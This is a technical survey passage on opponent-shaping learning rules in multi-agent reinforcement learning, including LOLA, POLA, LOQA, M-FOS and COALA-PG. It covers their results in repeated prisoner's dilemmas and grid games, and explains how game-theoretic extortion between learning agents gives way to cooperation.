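Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, but in Foerster and colleagues' ten training runs, about 80% of the coins a LOLA agent picked up matched the agent's own colour.

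Those agents could read each other's network weights. When they instead had to fit a model of the other agent to its observed moves, the share fell to about 60%, and training became less stable. An agent can't determine the other's weights from its moves, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For instance, rearranging a layer's units changes the order of the weights but not the agent's moves.

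### Lost convergence guarantees

LOLA can push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. At a fixed point of ordinary gradient learning, the gradient of agent 2's return with respect to its own policy parameters is zero, so the prediction term vanishes. The shaping term can remain nonzero because agent 1 may still gain from a change in agent 2's policy.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two cyclists who face in opposite directions on a tandem. They push with forces x and y and try to minimise the losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, respectively. Each wants to pedal forwards, but their forces should roughly cancel. Every pair of forces with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and the two losses then average 0.

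With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle at x + y = 4/3 instead, where the losses average 4/9. Each agent pushes harder because it expects its partner to ease off, as a naive learner would, but the partner does the same. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

LookAhead, an older rule that Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser published in 2010, keeps the prediction term but drops the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to any suitably stable equilibrium if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. However, LookAhead agents predict the other agent's step without trying to influence it, and they mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

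Stable Opponent Shaping combines the two rules. At every update it adds the shaping term to the LookAhead step with a weight between 0 (pure LookAhead) and 1 (LOLA with the prediction term restored). Two conditions limit the weight:

- If the shaping term pulls against the LookAhead step, the weight must be small enough for the combined step to keep at least a set fraction of its movement in the LookAhead direction. Letcher and colleagues used one half.
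- If the agents' ordinary gradients are almost zero, with a combined length below some threshold, the weight can't exceed the square of that length. At a length of 0.05, for example, the limit is 0.0025.

Shaping therefore fades out as the agents approach an equilibrium, and the rule has the same local guarantee as LookAhead. In the tandem game, it reached an average loss of 0. In 300 runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using it mostly learned tit-for-tat, with payoffs almost identical to LOLA's.

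The guarantee applies to poor resting points as well as good ones, so it doesn't favour cooperation. Letcher and colleagues set the second condition's threshold low, at 0.1, in the prisoner's dilemma so that shaping would not fade too early near a bad outcome. The shaping term produces the cooperation, and switching it off at the right time allows learning to converge.

### Two agents that both look ahead

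LOLA's formula models the other agent as a naive learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. Assuming that the other agent uses LOLA doesn't remove the error if both agents do it, because neither is then using plain LOLA. One can repeat the correction at higher orders, but the updates may grow without limit. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, they roughly double at each order.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, look directly for a pair of updates that are correct about each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the two agents' updates and α is the learning rate, they must satisfy

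f₁ = α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = α∇₂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each agent's update is then the best small step given the other's actual update, including how that update depends on the first agent's policy. Consistent LOLA (COLA) represents the update functions f₁ and f₂ as neural networks. It samples many pairs of policies, measures how far the two sides of each equation differ, and trains the networks to reduce the difference. The agents use the networks to learn the game only after this training.

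Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption also drove it away from equilibria. Willi and colleagues disproved this by finding a pair of updates for the tandem game that are fully consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's update, but that preserve none of the game's equilibria.

Consistency helps at high look-ahead rates. In a simple game where one player's loss is xy and the other's is −xy, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping diverge at any look-ahead rate above 1, while any consistent pair of linear updates converges at every rate. COLA was also the only method tested that reliably reached an even split in a one-round bargaining game at a high look-ahead rate.

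The benefit is less clear in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method Willi and colleagues tried ended in mutual defection, as expected when the shaping term is so small. With a rate of 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with close to the highest total payoff. But COLA's networks satisfied the equations less well in this game than in the others. At the low rate, their average error was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, whose false assumption matters little when steps are short.

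### Dependence on how the policy is written down

The same policy can be written with different parameters, and a LOLA step depends on which parameters the programmer picks. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.5, η is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If agent 1 adjusts p and q, the slopes are 0.5 and −1.5, so one step moves it from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.35).

If the agent instead adjusts its reciprocity r and its forgiveness q, the slopes are 0.5 and −1, because raising q with r fixed also raises p. The agent then moves to r = 0.05 and q = 0.4, so p = 0.45. It becomes less likely to return cooperation, whereas it became more likely to under the other description, even though the starting policy, payoffs and learning rule are the same.

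Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, show that how an agent's policy is parameterised can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. They tested memory-one agents in a game whose payoffs they could make more or less favourable to cooperation, with 20 runs at each payoff level. LOLA agents that adjusted one number per situation always found tit-for-tat once the researchers had tuned the learning settings. When a change of coordinates mixed those numbers together, LOLA agents never found it. LOLA agents with neural networks failed to find it when the payoffs were less favourable.

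Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits how far behaviour can change instead of how far the numbers can. Agent 1 looks for the new policy that minimises

its loss after agent 2's reply + β × (difference between its new and old behaviour).

Agent 2's predicted reply solves the same kind of problem from agent 2's side. The difference in behaviour is measured from the probabilities of each move in each situation, so it doesn't depend on the parameters that produce them. Zhao and colleagues prove that two ways of parameterising the same policies lead to the same new behaviour whenever these problems have unique solutions. Replacing each payoff with a straight-line approximation and penalising changes in the parameters instead gives LOLA.

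Solving the problem exactly is usually impossible, so POLA approximates the solution by taking many small gradient steps for each update. This approximation found tit-for-tat both when the policy was a neural network and when it was one number per situation, and it kept most of its success after the change of coordinates.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents networks that could remember the whole history of play. The payoffs were equivalent to those with b = 2 and c = 1, all divided by three. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a constant defector, while LOLA agents often learned to always defect. POLA worked about as well when agents had to model each other from observed moves, since the model only has to reproduce the other agent's behaviour.

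In the Coin Game, POLA agents scored close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 per step. LOLA agents soon learned to defect, and their training then became very unstable. Zhao and colleagues warn that differences between the experiments rule out a direct comparison with LOLA's earlier 80% result, which this finding seems to contradict. They also acknowledge that POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update.

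### Avoiding the other agent's learning step

Differentiating through another agent's update takes a lot of computation and memory, because the computer has to simulate the update, store every intermediate result and then work backward through them all. Second derivatives estimated from play are also noisy.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, models how the other agent chooses its moves instead of predicting its next update. It assumes agent 2 has an action value Q₂ for each move and picks a move with probability proportional to exp(Q₂). If agent 2 values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 2.5, it cooperates 38% of the time. If agent 1 becomes more reciprocal and the value of cooperating rises to 3, agent 2 cooperates 62% of the time.

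Agent 1 can therefore influence agent 2's policy through agent 2's returns, which depend on agent 1's later moves. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies agent 1's advantage in a round, meaning how much better things went than it expected, by the slope of the log-probability of its own move. LOQA adds the slope of the log-probability of agent 2's move:

A₁(t) × [∇₁ log π₁(t) + ∇₁ log π̂₂(t)].

A naive learner treats agent 2's policy π₂ as fixed, so the second slope is zero. In LOQA, the modelled policy π̂₂ depends on agent 1, and the standard policy-gradient method can estimate the slope from games already played.

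In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with LOQA learned a strategy similar to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Training for too long made the strategy worse, because once the agents cooperated in every round, they no longer practised responding to defection and became less likely to retaliate.

In a Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector they lost 0.05 per step, similar to POLA's loss of 0.03. Training took 2 hours, versus 8 for POLA.

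The difference grew on larger grids, where retaliating takes more moves and agents are less likely to discover it by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues' standard required agents to cooperate with copies of themselves and resist an agent that always defects. All three LOQA runs met it on every grid up to 6 × 6, and two did so at 7 × 7. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3.

Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues published in 2025, simplifies the same idea further. LOQA's extra slope says that agent 1's later moves affect how attractive agent 2's earlier move was. One can collect everything that multiplies a particular move by agent 1 and leave out the factor that makes agent 2's probabilities add up to 1. The weight on agent 1's move in round t is then

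A₁(t) + β · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …].

A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket adds up how well agent 1 has fared so far, giving recent rounds the most weight. Agent 1 therefore becomes more likely to help agent 2 when its own results have been better than expected, and more likely to hurt agent 2 when they have been worse.

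Suppose γ is 0.96, β is 1, and agent 2 has just defected, giving agent 1 an advantage of −1 in the first round. If agent 1 retaliates with a move that gives agent 2 an advantage of −1, the extra weight is (−1) × 0.96 × (−1) = 0.96, so training reinforces the retaliation. If agent 2's first move had instead given agent 1 an advantage of +1, the extra weight on the same retaliation would be −0.96. The rule only changes the weights in ordinary policy gradients, so it is practical for large networks, including language models.

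Neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment has been easy to reproduce in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered LOQA's published strategy in one of three runs with the settings in the LOQA paper, and in none of three with those in its released code. No code was available for Advantage Alignment's experiment, so they rebuilt it, and all six of their runs failed. The runs are few and don't test the Coin Game results, but they suggest that the outcome is sensitive to implementation details.

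### What each rule needs to know about the other agent

All of these rules need some information about the other agent beyond its moves, or a substitute for that information.

| Rule | The other agent's payoffs | The other agent's policy | Assumption about the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Needed | Its exact numbers, or a model fitted to its moves | Takes one naive gradient step |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | Needed | Its exact numbers | Takes one naive gradient step |
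| COLA | Needed | Its exact numbers | Uses the matching COLA update |
| POLA | Needed | Any model that behaves the same way | Improves its payoff in small changes of behaviour |
| LOQA | Needed to estimate its action values | Its action values, or an estimate of them | Favours moves with higher values |
| Advantage Alignment | Needed to estimate its advantages | Not needed directly | Favours moves with higher values |

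A developer who trains both agents knows each one's policy, objective and learning rate. An agent facing a stranger may be able to infer the stranger's policy from its moves, but moves alone don't show what the stranger is trying to maximise. A LOLA agent also has to guess the other's learning rate. If it guesses too low, the shaping term is too weak to prevent defection, as the running example shows.

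### Searching for shaping rules automatically

Lee and colleagues let a computer search for an update rule instead of deriving one. Their method is called Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). The rule is itself a neural network with 14,881 weights. After each match of 20 rounds, it reads a summary of what happened in each of the five memory-one situations:

- how often the situation came up;
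- how often the other agent cooperated in it;
- how likely the agent itself currently is to cooperate in it;
- how much the agent earned in it.

It also takes the agent's own payoff table as input, then outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation.

The search scores a rule by the agent's payoffs over a lifetime of 100 matches, starting from a random policy. It adds random noise to the rule's outputs and plays four lifetimes from the same start. It then makes a change more likely if the payoffs that followed were higher than in the other three lifetimes. The search never differentiates through the other agent's learning, so it avoids LOLA's second derivatives.

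In the first stage of the search, 40% of the weight goes to games against copies of the same rule, 40% to games against naive learners, and the remaining 20% to games against constant cooperators and constant defectors. Six further rounds add opponents trained to exploit the current rule.

Lee and colleagues describe the rule by its behavior because it can't be read as a formula. They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector scores 5 while the cooperator scores 0. The DUOS agent behaves very differently toward naive learners than toward copies of itself. After 50 matches, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. Over the whole lifetime, the naive learner averaged 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would have scored from mutual defection.

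To check that this was shaping and not just an effective final strategy, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the DUOS agent's last policy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds at the end. The changes in the DUOS agent's policy from match to match had drawn it into cooperating in the original games.

Two copies of the rule cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8% at the end. Copies from different training runs showed a similar pattern. In training games between copies, the search credited both agents with their average payoff, so it was choosing one rule for both sides, and the best such rule cooperates. This weakens the results as evidence that self-interest leads to cooperation.

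Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament with nine entrants. Two of them, M-FOS and SHAPER, learn to shape opponents by training for a long time against naive learners. M-FOS learns to choose a whole new policy after each match, while SHAPER uses a network that remembers earlier matches. The table shows what six of the entrants could learn about their opponents, and their average payoffs per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, excluding games against copies.

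| Entrant | Information about the opponent | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Its moves in the last match | 2.18 |
| LOLA | Its moves and payoffs; assumes a naive gradient step | 1.96 |
| SHAPER | Its moves in every round so far | 1.94 |
| M-FOS | Its full policy after each match | 1.91 |
| POLA | Its moves and payoffs; assumes a naive gradient step | 1.79 |
| Naive learner | Its full policy after each match | 1.64 |

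DUOS ranked first on total payoff, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It did not use the opponent's payoffs or policy. Neither did SHAPER, but most of the other methods had more information than DUOS. DUOS gained most against the naive learner, averaging 3.96. Without those games it would still rank first, with 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83.

The scores are low for a game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3. Among the five shaping methods in the table, DUOS and LOLA were the only pair in which both agents averaged more than 2. M-FOS and DUOS averaged 2.00 and 1.73 against each other, and POLA and DUOS averaged only 1.48 and 1.28. A rule that cooperates with its own copies may therefore fail to cooperate with a different shaping rule, at least within 50 short matches.

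Across five games, DUOS had the highest average score of the four methods that played all of them. It ranked second in a game of pure conflict, third in Chicken and fifth in the stag hunt. In Chicken and the stag hunt, it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma without further training.

DUOS came third in the Coin Game, where the search found no shaping rule. The game has too many situations to adjust each one separately, so Lee and colleagues only let the rule scale an ordinary policy-gradient step up or down, depending on which coins the two agents had last collected. Every multiplier the search found was between 0.99 and 1.00, which makes the rule almost identical to the naive learner's update.

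## How attempts to exploit learners turn into cooperation

An agent that can influence what a naive learner learns does best by exploiting it. Lee and colleagues' DUOS agents, for example, mostly defected while drawing naive learners into cooperating. But when two agents that have learned to exploit others train against each other, they often end up cooperating.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one player can fix a relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extorter uses this to make its gain over the mutual-defection payoff a chosen multiple of the other player's gain. In the donation game, mutual defection gives each player 0, so an extorter with a factor of 3 gets three times its opponent's payoff.

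In the running example, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never cooperates after a defection. If the other player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the extorter cooperates in 5x/7 of them. The extorter averages 2x − 5x/7 = 9x/7 per round, and the other player averages 10x/7 − x = 3x/7. The extorter earns three times as much as the other player for any x above 0, and the other player can't change this ratio by using a longer memory. If the other player always cooperates, the extorter earns 9/7 per round and the other player earns 3/7.

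The same calculation gives the strategy for any factor χ. The extorter never cooperates after its opponent defects, and it cooperates with probability (b + χc)/(χb + c) after its opponent cooperates.

| Extortion factor | Chance of cooperating after the other cooperates | Extorter's payoff against a full cooperator | The cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
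| 3 | 5/7 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4/7 | 1.43 | 0.14 |

As the factor grows, the extorter's reciprocity falls towards c/b, the level at which the other player no longer gains by cooperating. A greedier extorter therefore takes a larger share but gives the other player a weaker reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies. They write a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, plus a constant, as a fraction whose numerator is the determinant of a four-by-four matrix. One column of the matrix depends only on the first player's strategy, and another depends only on the payoffs, the weights and the constant. If the first player picks a strategy that makes these two columns equal, the determinant is zero whatever the other player does, so the whole sum is zero. Generous tit-for-tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, but it fixes the other player's payoff instead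 of the ratio between the two payoffs.

A naive learner gives in to extortion because it treats the extorter's strategy as fixed. Against the factor-3 extorter, the learner gives up 1 for each extra unit of cooperation and gets back 10/7, so its payoff gradient favours cooperation even if it starts by always defecting. Press and Dyson tested this with a factor of 5, in a game where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They ran ten simulations that differed in how easily the learner could adjust each of its probabilities. The learner reached full cooperation in all ten, which gave the extorter 3.94 and the learner 1.59, but they did not prove that this always happens.

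A player who expects the extorter to respond could refuse to cooperate until the extorter asks for less, but refusing lowers both players' payoffs and is pointless if the extorter never changes. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. When the sessions were long and people knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extorters had a higher average payoff than they would have had from mutual cooperation.

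Two extorters earn 0 against each other, because each can earn three times what the other earns only if both earn 0. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) shows that extortion is therefore unstable in a large population. In the running example, a player who always cooperates earns 3/7 against a factor-3 extorter, while extorters earn 0 against one another, so always cooperating earns more than extorting when nearly everyone extorts.

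Extorters can still help a population start cooperating. Among players who always defect, an extorter earns the same 0 as everyone else, so it can spread by chance. Once extorters are common, more cooperative strategies outperform them. When Hilbe and colleagues excluded strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and the largest populations almost never reached cooperation.

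### Rewarding an agent for its partner's whole course of learning

Press and Dyson's extorter is a finished strategy that somebody calculated. An agent can also learn to extort if its training rewards it for what happens while its partner learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced a method of this kind, M-FOS, which treats a whole repeated game as a single step in a longer game:

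1. The two agents play one episode, which is a full repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. The M-FOS agent reads both policies from the last episode and chooses its policy for the next one.
4. After 100 episodes, training adjusts the rule by which the M-FOS agent chooses policies, so as to raise its total reward over the whole sequence.

An M-FOS agent treats its partner's learning as part of the environment, like the rules of the game, so it needs no model of how the partner learns and no second derivatives. Unlike LOLA, which looks only one or a few updates ahead, it can accept losses in early episodes that lead to larger gains much later.

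Lu and colleagues calculated payoffs exactly from the agents' memory-one policies. On the running example's scale, the average payoffs per round were:

| Partner of the M-FOS agent | M-FOS agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| LOLA agent | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner earned less than 0, which it could have earned by always defecting. The factor-3 extorter above can never push its opponent below 0, but M-FOS can because it keeps changing its policy. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate policy and a defecting one. The learner takes small gradient steps, so it was still cooperating when M-FOS switched to defection.

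Lu and colleagues tested this explanation with a partner that saw the M-FOS agent's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before each episode. The partner had therefore already adapted to any policy switch when the episode began, and M-FOS settled on a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, with an average payoff of 1.29.

The result against LOLA is less secure because it depends on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each pairing. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, found the exploiting rule in the table. A policy-gradient method ended close to mutual cooperation, with scores of 0.97 for M-FOS and 0.98 for LOLA.

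M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other through a training schedule. Lu and colleagues first paired each agent only with naive learners, then slowly replaced these partners with other M-FOS agents until no naive learners were left. By the end, most of the agents played something close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because training such agents together from the beginning gives unstable results that depend heavily on the starting point.

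### One network with a long memory

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies and, in larger games, another to play them. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in Shaper, a single recurrent network that carries a memory from move to move. The memory lasts across episodes until a new partner arrives, so the network can respond both to the last few moves and to how its partner has changed. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network's weights and move towards those that earn higher rewards.

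In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds, Shaper averaged 1.9 per round on the running example's scale against a naive learner, which averaged −0.8. In the same test, M-FOS averaged 1.4 and its partner averaged −0.3.

To test whether memory of earlier episodes mattered, Khan and colleagues stopped the partner's learning after two episodes. Encouraging a partner to cooperate serves no purpose once it has stopped learning, and Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy. It averaged 1.2, while a version that lost its memory after every episode averaged 0.75.

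Shaping can also benefit the partner. In a grid game called IPD in the Matrix, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, and the mix of coins an agent holds sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners playing each other scored 5.6 each per episode. When Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper scored 22.4 and the learner 21.5. Shaper picked up most of the "defect" coins in the first 20 episodes. This left mainly "cooperate" coins for the learner, which learned that holding them was rewarding.

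Agents that had trained only against naive learners did not always score well when paired with each other. Khan and colleagues paired them in the same grid game without further training. Two Shaper agents scored 16.5 each, but when Shaper was paired with M-FOS, they scored only 7.3 and 5.1 respectively. Two agents trained by the Good Shepherd method, which has no memory of its own, scored 0 each, like two extorters. Either would have scored above 20 with Shaper.

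Khan and colleagues also found a weakness in the Coin Game, which provided much of the evidence for LOLA and its successors. Against a naive learner, The Good Shepherd scored 5.4 and Shaper scored 4.6. The Good Shepherd didn't need memory because the positions of the agents and coins often show who has just taken a coin. An experienced agent can also reach every coin before a beginner does, which stops the beginner from learning. A high score in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to reciprocate over many moves.

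### How to credit one move among many games

Reinforcement learners usually update from a batch of games, which creates a problem for an agent trying to shape them. A single move fully affects the current game but only slightly affects the partner's next update, which averages over the whole batch. That small effect then carries over into every later game.

Meulemans and colleagues derive a policy gradient that accounts for this, called COALA-PG. Suppose the agent plays B games in parallel with the same learning partner. For every move in every game, COALA-PG multiplies the slope of the move's log-probability by

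(1/B) × (the agent's remaining reward in this game's current episode) + (its reward in all later episodes, averaged over the B games),

and adds up the results.

For example, suppose the batch size B is 16, and cooperating once lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but shifts the partner enough to raise the agent's later reward by 0.5 in each game. The agent loses 1 and gains 8 in total. In COALA-PG's policy gradient, the move contributes −1/16 + 0.5 = 0.44, so it is reinforced. M-FOS's policy gradient leaves out the factor 1/B on the current episode, so the same move contributes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and is discouraged. The larger the batch, the more the current episode outweighs the benefit of shaping in M-FOS.

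COALA-PG also adds up the contributions from the B games instead of averaging them. Each move's effect on the partner shrinks in proportion to 1/B, so averaging would make the whole learning signal vanish in large batches. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true gradient on average. COALA-PG doesn't require access to the partner's policy or learning rule, but the agent must train with partners whose learning it can observe.

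The COALA-PG experiments used recurrent networks that played 20 episodes of 10 rounds against each partner, in batches of 16 games. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents first drew them into cooperating, then exploited them towards the end of the 20 episodes. Agents with the same kind of network but trained with M-FOS's gradient defected from the beginning and earned less. The earlier M-FOS experiments on the prisoner's dilemma used exact payoffs, so the agents did not have to learn from a limited batch.

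### Why extortion gives way to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain learned cooperation in three steps, which they first tested with exact gradients and memory-one policies. They call an agent learning-aware if its training rewards it for its effect on its partner's learning.

Learning-aware agents first trained against naive learners, and learned to extort them even when starting from constant defection. Press and Dyson's formula for extortion fitted the 64 learned policies much better than it fitted 64 random ones. The fit was not perfect, possibly because the formula describes the long-run payoffs of a fixed strategy, whereas the agents maximised their reward over the partner's whole course of learning.

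Two extorters trained against each other both became cooperative. For reactive strategies, the gradient shows why. Two factor-3 extorters at (5/7, 0) defect against each other, but each has a reciprocity of 5/7, well above the threshold of 1/2, so each gains by cooperating more. Neither cooperates at first, so only q matters, and its slope is 0.875. Both players therefore start to forgive defections, which brings back some cooperation, and then p rises as well.

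Wolfe and Plotkin showed that identical learners move along a circle around tit-for-tat, which lets us work out where two extorters end up when they learn against each other. In this simple model, two factor-3 extorters with equal learning rates reach (1, 2/7), where they cooperate in every round and earn 1 each. If the factor is above about 4.6, the pair's reciprocity falls to 1/2 before they reach full cooperation, and learning stops there. Two factor-10 extorters, for example, end up cooperating in only 16% of rounds.

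Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in groups. These agents came to cooperate with one another when the group also included naive agents, but stayed in mutual defection when it did not. Without naive agents, no agent's policy changes between the episodes of a sequence, so there is no learning to observe or shape. The learning-aware agents' gradients are then the same as those of naive learners, and they also end up in mutual defection.

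Naive learners thus give learning-aware agents a reason to stop always defecting. When every agent in a mixed group always defects, the only small policy change that raises a learning-aware agent's return is cooperating more often after rounds in which it defected and its partner cooperated. This change rewards naive learners for cooperating. It also makes the agent reciprocal, which gives other learning-aware agents a reason to cooperate with it. When Meulemans and colleagues started a mixed group at near-constant defection, the learning-aware agents soon learned to extort the naive learners and somewhat later cooperated with one another.

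Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either, because an agent that departs from it slightly can teach naive learners to cooperate faster. The resulting policies are no longer strict tit-for-tat, but they still cooperate fully with each other.

The recurrent networks showed the same pattern in groups where 75% of partners were naive. COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. Groups trained with M-FOS's gradient, or with a gradient that ignored batches, ended up defecting. But when M-FOS agents trained with COALA-PG agents and naive learners, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents averaged about 0.85 each against one another. The training procedure required knowing which learners were naive, because it used the COALA-PG gradient for games with them and an ordinary policy gradient for the rest.

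### Why LOLA fails when it looks too far ahead

LOLA agents cooperate even without naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by noting that each LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner, one that starts from the partner's current policy and takes one or more naive gradient steps.

If the imagined partner takes only a few learning steps, the LOLA agent faces both of the pressures found in a mixed group. It has an incentive to shape the imagined partner, because that partner learns, and an incentive to give in and cooperate, because the imagined partner still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to extort.

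After many steps, the imagined partner differs greatly from the real one and has learned to comply with extortion. The LOLA agent then learns to extort this compliant partner. The real partner also learns to extort in this way, and neither complies with the other.

In exact calculations, LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but not when they looked many steps ahead. To check whether the failing agents had gone back to constant defection, Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against a policy that had been trained with 20 look-ahead steps. The policy extorted the learner, so it was not constantly defecting. The researchers then added the ordinary gradient against the real partner's current policy to LOLA's update, which improved results at long look-aheads. They chose the weight on this gradient separately for each number of steps, so the experiment supports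 the explanation but does not provide a single weight that works for every number of steps.

### CleanUp-lite

Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player grid game in which cooperation takes many moves. An orchard lies on one side of the grid and a river on the other. Each apple an agent picks is worth 1 point, but dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples stop growing once there are three patches of it. Cleaning the river earns nothing directly and takes time away from picking apples, so each agent does better if the other cleans. An agent can also try to "zap" the other, which freezes it for five time steps if the zap succeeds.

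COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners earned more than agents trained using the other gradients. They influenced the learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the agents themselves did. The learners still earned more on average than they did with the other trained agents, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew.

In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other than agents trained with the other gradients did. They also zapped less and earned more. Each result comes from five runs.

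In the mixed groups in CleanUp-lite, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma, each naive agent started as a copy of a learning-aware agent and then learned on its own, because learning from scratch would have been too slow. This is closer to LOLA, whose imagined learner also starts from another shaping agent's policy. The CleanUp-lite results therefore don't show whether naive agents that start with no knowledge of the game would have the same effect.

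### Adapting to a partner within one game

All of these methods need partners that update their policies while the agent observes them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) replace those partners with networks that adapt to their opponent during a single game. A recurrent network's weights stay fixed while it plays, but its memory accumulates evidence about its opponent. If it has trained with enough different opponents, it can use this evidence to identify the kind it is facing and adjust its behaviour.

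Weis and colleagues trained such networks in repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with the running example's payoffs. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player whose five probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods, A2C, which is a standard policy-gradient method, and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a new method in which the network learns to predict whole games, including its own moves. To choose a move, a PPI agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, then raises the probability of the option that does better. After each set of games, they retrained the network on all the games it had played so far, so it learned to predict its improved choices.

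With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate in ten runs with different random seeds. Weis and colleagues attribute this to each agent playing both roles from the mixed groups. During a game, each agent adapts quickly to its opponent, so the opponent can shape it much as it would shape a naive learner. Between games, training slowly changes each agent's weights and rewards it for exploiting the other's quick adaptation. Each agent can therefore extort the other, and the pressure on both to give in leads them to cooperate.

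Two changes to the training made the agents defect:

- **Opponents identified in advance.** Each agent received its opponent's five probabilities if it faced a memory-one player, or a row of zeros if it faced a learning agent. It no longer had to infer anything from play, so it could use a separate, unresponsive policy against learning agents.
- **No memory-one players.** The agents trained only against each other. They met too few kinds of opponent to have a reason to learn to adapt.

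In both cases, a learning agent no longer adjusts to other learning agents during a game. Another agent then gains nothing by trying to shape it, and the two are back in the same situation as naive learners.

### Testing the steps one at a time

Weis and colleagues also built the proposed sequence in stages, mainly with PPI agents. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players and confirmed that it moved towards the best reply within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 per round and leaving it with a smaller share. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during games, and weight updates then made both more cooperative from the start of a game.

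These experiments show that each step can follow from the one before, but not that agents in the mixed pool take the same route, since those agents learn to adapt, extort and cooperate all at once. Snapshots from early in the mixed training offer some direct evidence that they do. Agents trained with either method tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as it went on.

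A simpler explanation could account for part of the result. Some random memory-one players reward cooperation, so an agent that can't identify its opponent has reason to cooperate with any player that cooperates in return. Two learning agents might recognise this behaviour in each other and cooperate without learning to extort. Both changes to the training would also disrupt this kind of cooperation. Training two first-stage agents against each other, with no extortion stage in between, would help distinguish the explanations.

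The effect of the second change to the training is also harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. PPI networks normally begin by learning to predict 200,000 games between random memory-one players. When Weis and colleagues removed the memory-one players from the pool, they also replaced these games with random sequences of moves, so PPI agents lost both their varied opponents and their early experience of players who respond to each other. A2C agents have no pretraining stage and still fell into defection, so losing the varied opponents was enough to cause defection among them.

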